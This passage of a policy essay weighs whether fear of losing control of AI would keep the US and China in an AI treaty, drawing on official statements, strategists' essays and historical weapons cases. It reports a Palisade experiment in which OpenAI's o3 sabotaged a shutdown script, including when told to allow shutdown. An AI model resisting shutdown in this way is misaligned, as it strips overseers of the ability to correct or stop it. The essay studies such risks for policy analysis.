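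But this understanding concerns who orders an attack. A state could require a general to approve every strike and still build a misaligned superintelligence in a data centre. The commitment is also vague, and VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that Washington has not explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander might have to confirm each strike or only approve the whole operation.

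Pre-release testing is more relevant to loss of control, because officials who want it must think a developer's own model could be dangerous. But Bessent did not mention checks before a project uses a model internally, and those would matter most in a sprint.

Public statements may also hide what leaders think. A president who admitted to being afraid of AI might encourage a rival to demand concessions, or alarm investors. One who privately wanted a treaty might talk up the American lead to bargain from strength. Public confidence like Trump's, or a solemn warning from another leader, is therefore only modest evidence of whether the speaker is afraid.

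### Views in Congress

A president would probably decide whether to leave a treaty, but Congress would have to pay for a government sprint. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but could not fund a sprint itself, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The recommendation shows that a sprint was already a respectable idea in Washington before any treaty existed to forbid it.

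By contrast, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, evidently believes that loss of control is possible and that avoiding it matters more than winning. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Ansari shared it and wrote that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her demand would bind American laboratories first, which suggests she also thinks an American project could be the one to lose control.

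One representative's view cannot stand for that of Congress, and sharing an essay commits her to little. But her view and the commission's show how widely people in the same legislature can disagree. To last ten years, a treaty would have to survive five House elections, any of which might bring in more members who agree with the commission.

### The advice strategists give

Officials also hear from strategists, who disagree about where the danger lies. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period comes before artificial general intelligence arrives. During this period, governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. They assume the worst, and a misreading could cause a crisis. She thinks a fast and fairly open race would shorten this period, and that the technology, once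 it existed, could help leaders avoid war by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next essay that speed itself is the problem. He writes that developers train AI on more data than anyone can review, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably understand or control the resulting systems. He thinks competition makes this worse. Around 2023, he says, companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported only days or weeks of outside testing. He attributes the change partly to more mature procedures and partly to competitive pressure. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

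Much of this disagreement comes from different timelines. Kreps assumes that artificial general intelligence is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A leader who accepts Kreps's timeline expects to have at least 15 years to solve the control problem and can worry about misunderstandings first. If Brundage is right, a sprint begun in 2027 could produce dangerous systems within one presidential term.

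The only AI failures Kreps considers are errors in a model's output, which could mislead officials in a crisis, and she expects shared procedures to deal with them. She does not discuss AI escaping human control, so an official who learned about AI from her essay would have little reason to fear what the AI itself might do in a sprint. But in arguing for speed, she assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's progress through published tests and measures of computing power. A state that had just broken a treaty would probably hide its progress. By her reasoning, that would make its sprint dangerous, because its rival would have to guess how far it had got.

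In the same collection, James Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI would not allow a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or to build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never properly test such a plan, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that came second in AI would still be safe from invasion. Losing a sprint, or staying in the treaty while a rival sprinted, would then be less bad, so a smaller chance of losing control of AI could be enough to keep a state in the treaty.

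Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China calls for controls on AI because it intends to cheat. They write that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet arms control violations. They also think inspectors could never verify an AI treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

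Their article acknowledges the control problem. It describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven of 100. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that it is "incredibly important" to find some way of controlling the spread of such systems, by which they mean their spread to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

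It is hard to know how much weight the authors give this evidence. A footnote explains that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the middle section of the article, which includes the experiment, and that the section's ideas came from one author's conversation with the model. The authors edited the section and published it under their names, so they presumably accept it. If so, they believe that AI can resist its operators, yet they still recommend a race. Persuading an American official that loss of control is possible may therefore not be enough to make that official support staying in a treaty.

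Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Wang, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. They offer no measurements to support this prediction, but Dodge and Hochberg's article shows that informed people can reason this way.

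### What Beijing says

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the official Chinese account reported by Global Times. On its face, Xi's statement goes further than anything Trump said there. It covers AI in general, and "always" would include systems far more capable than today's.

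But "human control" can mean either that a person decides whether to fire a weapon, or that people can still correct and shut down an AI that has aims of its own. Xi had used the idea in the first sense in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting included no specific limits on military AI, according to Centrum.cz, so it did not clearly support Bessent's version of the agreement.

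The actions of China's armed forces may be more informative. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and would keep doing so until a catastrophic error forced everyone to reconsider. If he is right, the army is accepting some loss of human judgement in return for speed, as a sprinting state would.

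China has also proposed international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and suggested a new World AI Cooperation Organisation. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to build an institution in which Beijing sets the rules. They also argue that China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down.

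This reading is difficult to refute with China's speeches, because China would say much the same things whether it feared superintelligence or was merely behind. A government might also fear superintelligence and be glad that a treaty would hold back its rival. The two motives would lead China to act differently only if its position improved. If it still wanted strict limits after catching up, or let foreign inspectors into its most advanced data centres, it would be accepting a burden that an unworried state would avoid.

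### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not, at least in public, talk or behave as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI governance, who finds that the story that China is in such a race was built and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Some of these people may believe the story, and others may be exaggerating a threat that benefits them.

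China's chip purchases fit this conclusion. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought their chips were probably many years behind. A state in a desperate hurry would probably buy every good chip it could get. But Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, in which at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Those organisations wanted computing power, but they were not necessarily racing to superintelligence.

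Even if China is not racing to build superintelligence, fear may not be the reason. China may lack the chips, or its leaders may care more about using AI in factories and government. They may also doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers in general are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they see concrete evidence.

The explanations have different consequences for a treaty. If China is holding back out of fear, it should continue to do so when it gets better chips. If it is holding back because it is short of chips, its restraint will last only as long as the shortage. If its leaders doubt that superintelligence is possible, one convincing demonstration could start a sprint, unless it also frightened them. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

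Their evidence is about public behaviour, which they acknowledge would not reveal a secret programme. Their claim is still useful against Dodge and Hochberg, who infer China's intentions from its record on trade agreements and from the history of other states. Neither side has evidence of what Xi and his advisers say about superintelligence in private.

### The dialogue between the two governments

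For fear to keep both states in a treaty, each government must also believe that the other is afraid. Talks could help. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Both men are economic officials, and the talks took place through channels the two governments had set up for trade.

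At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI" dialogue. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

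Both statements describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", without committing either government to a position on what the risks are. Bessent later said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

The Shenzhen meeting produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that officials on both sides should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, UDN reported. In a Caixin column published three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two sides discuss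 what developers must do before they release a system.

The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence than the speeches. If an American AI escaped its developers' control and Washington reported this to Beijing, the report would embarrass the United States and might reveal how capable its AI was. Washington would therefore be unlikely to send it unless it thought the danger was serious, so Beijing would learn about the incident and also that Washington was worried. But a government might keep quiet for the same reasons, and its rival could not easily tell whether it was hiding an incident or had none to report.

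### What each side can know about the other's fear

Each government now has good reasons to doubt that the other fears a rushed AI sprint. Beijing has heard an American president say that whoever wins AI wins, and has seen him tighten chip controls three days before a summit. Xi has called for human control of AI, but people like Dodge and Hochberg advise Washington to treat such calls as a trick.

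These doubts could end a treaty even if both governments were privately afraid. In the earlier example, a state that saw a 30% danger in leaving had to be 78% confident that its rival would stay before it would stay itself. Suppose both governments see that danger, and each assumes that a frightened rival would stay and an unworried one would leave. If each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other is frightened, both will leave, although both would have stayed if each had known the other was frightened.

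Personal trust between leaders may narrow the gap for a while. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump had only two years left in office, and a successor would not inherit his confidence in Xi. Xi would have to work out the new president's beliefs from scratch, perhaps from campaign speeches written to sound tough on China.

### The missing evidence about a state's own sprint

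None of the American or Chinese statements above is direct evidence that either government thinks its own rushed project would be dangerous, which is the belief self-deterrence most depends on. A government that feared only its rival's AI would have as much reason to leave a treaty and get ahead as to join one.

The most relevant American statements suggest that officials do not fear a rushed sprint by their own side. When Bessent spoke of dangerous models in November, he meant Chinese ones, and his remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This was partly justified, since he was talking about cyberattacks. But officials who think danger comes from the other side's AI would see a sprint as a safety measure. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control applies in principle to Chinese AI, but he did not say that a Chinese project might be the one to fail.

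American officials had fresh examples of American systems breaking their developers' rules, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. They could conclude that a rushed government project would have similar accidents with more capable systems, or that private companies are careless and a disciplined national project under military security would do better. An official who drew the second conclusion might firmly believe that losing control of AI is a real danger and be more willing to support a government sprint because of it.

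Officials might also hold such a belief without expressing it. A government planning a sprint would not announce that the project might kill its own citizens, and one that had rejected a sprint as too dangerous might not want its rival to know. Officials may also never have considered the question, because there is no treaty to leave. The people best placed to warn a leader would be running the project, and their budgets and careers would depend on its going ahead.

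Rules that a government imposed on itself would be better evidence that it believes the danger. It might require a classified AI project to pass an independent safety review before using each new model, or let the reviewers stop work. Such rules would slow the government's own project and benefit it only if the danger were real. The June order to Anthropic was binding and costly, but it is weaker evidence because it restrained a company rather than the government.

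A wargame could test the belief more directly. Researchers could give one group of officials a six-month lead and an ambiguous sign that their own model was misaligned, and tell a second group that the sign came from the rival's model. If the first group carried on while the second called for an immediate halt, that would suggest officials fear AI mainly when it belongs to someone else. But the players would know that nobody could really die, so they might take risks they would refuse in office.

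## Have states held back before from fear of their own weapons?

Officials in some past weapons programmes had to decide what to do about a real danger to their own side, which players in a wargame do not. The four cases here are the wartime American atomic bomb, the British hydrogen bomb, Soviet biological weapons, and the superpowers' nuclear arsenals after scientists warned of nuclear winter. In each case it matters what danger the decision-makers knew of, how large they thought it was, whether they slowed down, and why. Many of the best-known stories come from memoirs and interviews decades later, which are weaker evidence than documents from the time.

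### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the first reactions might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, also in the group, did the calculation and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely". He told this story in a 1991 interview, published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

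A nuclear fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons give off X-rays, and most of this energy passes through the nearby air without heating it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the gains and losses in a classified Los Alamos report of August 1946. Their "safety factor" was the loss divided by the gain, and the air could ignite only if it fell below 1.

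Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed the worst case, that the nuclei would react every time they collided. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as low as about 1.6, but only above 100 billion degrees. In a public article that March, Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the air around it to about one million degrees.

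The report came 13 months after Trinity, the first atomic test, so it cannot show exactly what the scientists knew beforehand. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that without measurements of the reactions, the scientists could not strictly rule out ignition. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions in the 1950s and found fusion less likely than the report had assumed.

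The Berkeley group did get a closely related question wrong that summer. Bethe told Horgan that they had thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but that this turned out to be very difficult. In 1954, American weapon designers instead underestimated a hydrogen bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

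Bethe sounded more certain as the years passed. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In his 1946 article, he called existing bombs "safe by enormous margins" but wanted a detailed new check before anyone tested an improved one. By 1976, he called ignition "simply impossible", and by then he had better evidence. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) described a calculation by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which Batzel directed. The calculation assumed a 375-megaton explosion and reaction rates far above the measured ones, and the reactions in the air still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Bethe was right about the physics, but his certainty in 1976 is a poor guide to how certain anyone could have been in July 1945.

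### Compton's three in a million

The best-known part of the story is also the least reliable. Recounting a conversation with Compton in a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

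Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was never a matter of probabilities. He also said that Compton had not seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed on a stricter rule, under which nobody could build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. Both versions are recollections from more than a decade later, and no known wartime document sets a numerical limit.

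If Compton did set the limit that Buck reported, it was very strict by the standards of the AI debate. In the earlier worked example, a state would leave an AI treaty unless the probability of losing control was above about 17%, which is more than 50,000 times Compton's supposed limit. Yet even a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone is large, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945 and the expected toll would be roughly 7,000 deaths, before counting future generations.

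There is no sign that the fear delayed the bomb. To their credit, the scientists took the danger seriously, and a few theorists investigated it while everyone else kept working. They had a reassuring answer long before anyone was ready to test. Because the scientists never had to choose between the bomb and safety, nobody can tell whether they would have stopped.

They also seem not to have told the country's civilian leaders about the decision. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he found no evidence that they did. Adolf Hitler apparently did hear of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled in a memoir that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a star.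 However, Inside Science attributes Germany's decision not to build a bomb mainly to logistical problems.

### Windscale and the hurry for a hydrogen bomb

Britain faced a more ordinary danger, that a reactor accident would spread radioactive material across the country. Its planners knew this in the 1940s, when they designed two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for bombs. They rejected the American practice of cooling with water and used air instead, partly because a loss of water could cause a disaster and Britain had few places remote enough to risk one. The physicist John Cockcroft also insisted on filters, which became known as Cockcroft's Folly, at the tops of the chimneys. So fear of an accident changed the design, at a modest cost, before the programme became urgent.

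In 1954, the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb. It wanted to test one before international pressure put an end to testing, and hoped success would persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again. The Windscale reactors now had to produce more plutonium, as well as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in the weapons. Lorna Arnold, a historian of the British nuclear programme, describes in *Windscale 1957* (1992) how staff loaded the reactors with materials the designers had not planned for and trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans to raise output.

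They also went longer between the operations that kept the reactors' graphite safe. Neutrons knock atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. Operators therefore had to warm the reactor from time to time to release the energy gradually. During one of these operations, on 8 October 1957, they heated the reactor a second time because the release seemed to be dying away. Their instruments did not show the temperature of its hottest parts. Two days later, they found the fuel on fire, and on 11 October they put it out with water, knowing that this might cause an explosion.

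The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Later studies estimated that the fallout would eventually cause about 30 to 100 cancer deaths. The fallout would have been worse without Cockcroft's filters.

An official inquiry reported before the end of October. Its chairman, William Penney, was also in charge of designing Britain's bombs. He blamed the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast, and he criticised the instruments and the organisation's management. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a shorter account because he feared that the full report would damage his negotiations with Washington. The public did not see it until 1988.

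The managers knew that graphite stored energy but did not fully understand how it would behave in reactors they were running in new ways. They seem never to have estimated the chance of a fire and judged the bomb worth the risk. They made a series of changes that each looked tolerable, to meet a deadline ministers cared about. A state with a short lead might cut safety work in much the same way, without ever deciding to be reckless.

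Britain never restarted either reactor. But on 8 November, less than a month after the fire, it successfully tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield of more than a megaton. Newer reactors at Calder Hall, next to Windscale, could also make plutonium, so the government could close the two dangerous reactors without giving up the weapon.

### Soviet anthrax and the escape at Sverdlovsk

Of the four cases, the Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest to a breach of an AI treaty, although the Soviet Union cheated in secret and did not withdraw. It signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons, and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe an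 enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people.

The managers of the Soviet biological weapons program knew that germs could escape, so they vaccinated workers and filtered the air leaving their buildings. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved this explanation in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994. They interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that extended about four kilometres from the plant, in the direction the wind was blowing on 2 April. Farm animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team calculated that the plant might have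 released less than a gram of spores.

The cause of the leak is less certain. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. He was repeating what colleagues had told him. Meselson's evidence shows where the spores came from, but not who made the mistake.

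Moscow did not stop the programme after the deaths. According to Alibek, the military moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where he ran a much larger plant. Physical evidence supports him on this, because American teams later helped to dismantle the plant. The programme shrank only around 1990, after a senior scientist defected to Britain and Western governments put pressure on Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered it to end in 1992 and admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Some Western experts doubt that all the work stopped.

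Alibek says he believed at the time that the Americans had a secret programme too. If his superiors believed the same, they would have expected to fall behind by obeying the convention. They also had little to fear from an accident. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so an escape would kill people near the plant but not the leadership in Moscow. Secrecy removed the remaining pressure to close the plant, because families who thought bad meat had killed their relatives had no reason to demand it.

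### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the purest test of self-deterrence in this group, because a nuclear attack might ruin the attacker's own harvests even if nobody fired back. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues made the idea famous in *Science* in December 1983. They argued that nuclear explosions would set cities on fire and that the smoke would rise high enough to block sunlight for months. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They found that even 100 megatons could have severe effects if it burned enough cities.

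Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or oceans to moderate the cooling. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that a three-dimensional model gave much milder results. They still expected enough cooling to threaten food supplies, but they thought the most apocalyptic predictions were now very improbable.

In a 1985 report to Congress, the US Defense Department accepted that a nuclear war might cool the climate, but stressed how uncertain the estimates were and concluded that its existing policies, including research on missile defence, were the right response. Indirect evidence also suggests that the findings did not reach the war plans. Lynn Eden shows in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American planners had for decades estimated the damage from blast and left out the damage from fire. They were therefore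 unlikely to choose targets based on how much smoke the fires would produce.

The Soviet evidence is more suggestive. Soviet scientists ran their own climate models and also predicted severe cooling. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. The Soviet stockpile peaked around 1986 and then shrank, which fits his account. But he said this more than a decade later, and he had other reasons to cut weapons, including their cost and his wish for better relations with the West. No public document shows that either government changed its targets because of nuclear winter.

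Alan Robock and Toon returned to the subject in 2012 with modern climate models. In *Self-Assured Destruction*, they argued that a large first strike would be suicidal even if the victim never retaliated, because the smoke would destroy the attacker's agriculture. Others dispute how much smoke would rise. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found far less smoke in the upper atmosphere than Robock and Toon's work had assumed. Meanwhile, the United States and Russia each kept well over a thousand strategic warheads on missiles and at bomber bases.

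No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and fear of damaging the climate might have helped to restrain leaders. But they also feared retaliation, and nobody can tell how much each fear mattered. As in the North Korean case, states could also own the weapons without risking the harm they feared from using them, which may not be true of superintelligence.

### What carries over

The four dangers differ in how well anyone could calculate them and in who would suffer.

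| Danger | Could anyone calculate it in advance? | Who would suffer? | What did decision-makers do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Largely, from known physics | Everyone | Checked, then went ahead |
| Windscale fire | Only roughly | Mainly people in Britain | Took early precautions, then hurried; closed the reactors afterwards |
| Anthrax escape | An escape was foreseeable, but not when or how large | Soviet citizens near the plant | Moved production and enlarged it |
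| Nuclear winter | Yes, but the models disagreed | Everyone, including the attacker and neutral states | Made no known change to war plans |

Loss of control over AI would endanger everyone, as a burning atmosphere would, but the risk is much harder to calculate. Bethe could use tested theory and check it against the stars, which contain the same elements at higher temperatures than a bomb would produce in air. AI researchers have no accepted equation for a superintelligence's aims and no natural example to check one against. A government worried about a sprint would probably receive evidence more like that for nuclear winter, with serious experts on both sides, and could easily believe the more convenient estimate.

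The accidents at Windscale and Sverdlovsk are better guides to how a hurried project might go. Both programmes had accidents despite their safety measures. But each government stayed in power and could try again, which may be why it could tolerate the risk. A leader who understood that an AI failure might leave nobody to try again would have a stronger reason to hold back than Macmillan or the Soviet leadership did.

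There is no clear evidence in any of the four cases that leaders gave up a weapon they wanted because they feared what it would do to their own side. This does not prove that leaders never would, because no leader in these cases clearly believed that going ahead was likely to destroy his own country. Yudkowsky and Soares think an informed leader would believe that about superintelligence.

Four chosen cases also cannot show how often states hold back from fear of their own weapons. Even if states did so 30% of the time, a random sample of four cases would contain no restraint about a quarter of the time. These four are not a random sample, because historians write more about programmes that went ahead than about ideas that officials dropped early. Even the best-documented case, the atomic bomb, is an imperfect guide to AI. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*,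 recommends treating the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby land, since a similar project could turn out differently a second time.

Another possible case is Richard Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. He publicly cited their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which sounds like self-deterrence. But his advisers also thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them. The danger may have weighed more with him because he had little to gain from keeping the weapons, whereas a state tempted to leave an AI treaty would think it had an enormous amount to gain.

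## Does the danger prevent exit, or only make an exit worse?

A state with an enormous amount to gain might leave an AI treaty even if its leaders knew that a sprint was dangerous. The danger therefore persuades some leaders to stay, but makes the outcome worse when others leave anyway.

One way to compare these effects is to multiply two probabilities, both measured over the life of the treaty:

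total risk = chance of exit × chance of loss of control given exit.

All the numbers in this table are invented. A state with a long lead is more likely to leave, because it has a better chance of winning, but it also has more time for safety work.

| Lead | Chance of exit | Chance of loss of control given exit | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Short | 8% | 45% | 3.6% |

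Shortening the lead prevents more than half of the exits but makes each remaining one three times as dangerous, so the total risk rises. A shorter lead lowers the total risk only if it cuts exits by more than two-thirds, to below about 6.7%.

The other members might still prefer the short lead, because they also fear being dominated. Suppose a state that leaves and keeps control of its AI would dominate the others 75% of the time with a long lead and 25% of the time with a short one. The chance of domination is then about 13% with the long lead (0.20 × 0.85 × 0.75) and about 1% with the short one. Many governments would accept an extra 0.6 percentage points of total risk to reduce the chance of domination by that much. A government that cared mainly about human survival would not, so members of the same treaty could disagree about whether to shorten each other's leads.

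### When more danger means less risk

A more dangerous sprint can lower the total risk if it frightens enough leaders into staying in the treaty. For example, a state might have a 20% chance of leaving if it sees no danger, with that chance falling by four percentage points for every ten points of danger it sees. The table compares leaders who judge the danger correctly with leaders who see only half of it.

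| Real danger | Chance of exit if leaders see all of it | Total risk | Chance of exit if leaders see half of it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 4% | 1.6% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |

If leaders judge the danger of a sprint accurately, the total risk peaks when that danger is 25%. Above that level, each increase in danger deters enough exits to outweigh the extra harm. If leaders see only half the danger, the total risk keeps rising until the actual danger reaches 50%, because underestimating the danger makes them more likely to leave without reducing the harm if they do.

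### The state most likely to leave

One departure is enough to start a sprint, so a treaty depends more on the least cautious member capable of sprinting than on the average member. That state is likely to be the one that most underrates the danger or most fears its rival, so the states that leave are not typical of those that could.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a similar problem, the unilateralist's curse, in a 2016 paper. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each makes some error in judging its value, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, so it happens too often even if everyone means well. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

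The same reasoning applies to a sprint. Suppose the real danger is 40%, and a state will leave if it puts the danger below 17%, the threshold from the earlier example. If governments' estimates are centred on the truth with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a single government has about a 6% chance of guessing low enough to leave. The chance that at least one leaves is 12% with two governments and 28% with five. On average, those that left would put the danger at about 10%, a quarter of its real size.

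A long treaty makes this worse, because each new leader judges the danger afresh. If two states each had five leaders during the treaty, there would be ten chances to make the mistake, and a 48% chance that at least one leader would make it. That figure assumes the leaders' errors are independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because leaders would rely on much of the same evidence and so tend to be right or wrong together.

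A government that underrates the danger would also do less safety work, which would make its sprint more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, half of all leaders are worried and half are dismissive. A worried leader has a 2% chance of leaving the treaty and would run a sprint with a 20% danger, while a dismissive leader has a 10% chance of leaving and would run one with a 50% danger. The average danger is 35% across all leaders but 45% across those who leave, because five out of six leaders who leave are dismissive.

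In this example, the total risk is 2.7%. It would fall only to 2.5% if better evidence stopped every worried leader from leaving, but to about 1.5% if that evidence halved exits by dismissive leaders. People who campaign on the danger of AI would therefore achieve more by reaching dismissive leaders than by reaching worried ones.

A state that leaves the treaty because it fears its rival may understand the danger of a rushed sprint perfectly well. It would rush because it thinks the rival is about to start sprinting or already has. Better evidence about the rival might stop such a state, but learning more about AI would do little to change its decision.

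The analogy with the unilateralist's curse fails because the people in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's account want the same thing and differ only in judgement, whereas a state that wins a sprint would gain at the others' expense. A state might therefore estimate the danger correctly and still leave the treaty. This difference also weakens their proposed remedy, which is for each person to defer to some extent to the group's view. Colleagues with a common goal might agree to that, but a state seeking dominance has no reason to defer to the states it wants to dominate.

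The scientists in the HIV example also cannot take back a published discovery, whereas treaty members can respond to an exit. They have weeks or months to bargain with the departing state, punish it or attack its data centres. The danger of a rushed sprint matters in a new way for each of these responses.

### Threatening to leave

A leader can use the danger as a threat without wanting to sprint. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Nobody would believe a leader who threatened to destroy the world over a trade dispute, but a leader can believably take a step that might end in disaster. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He later compared it to two climbers tied together on a cliff. One can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where he might slip, without threatening to jump.

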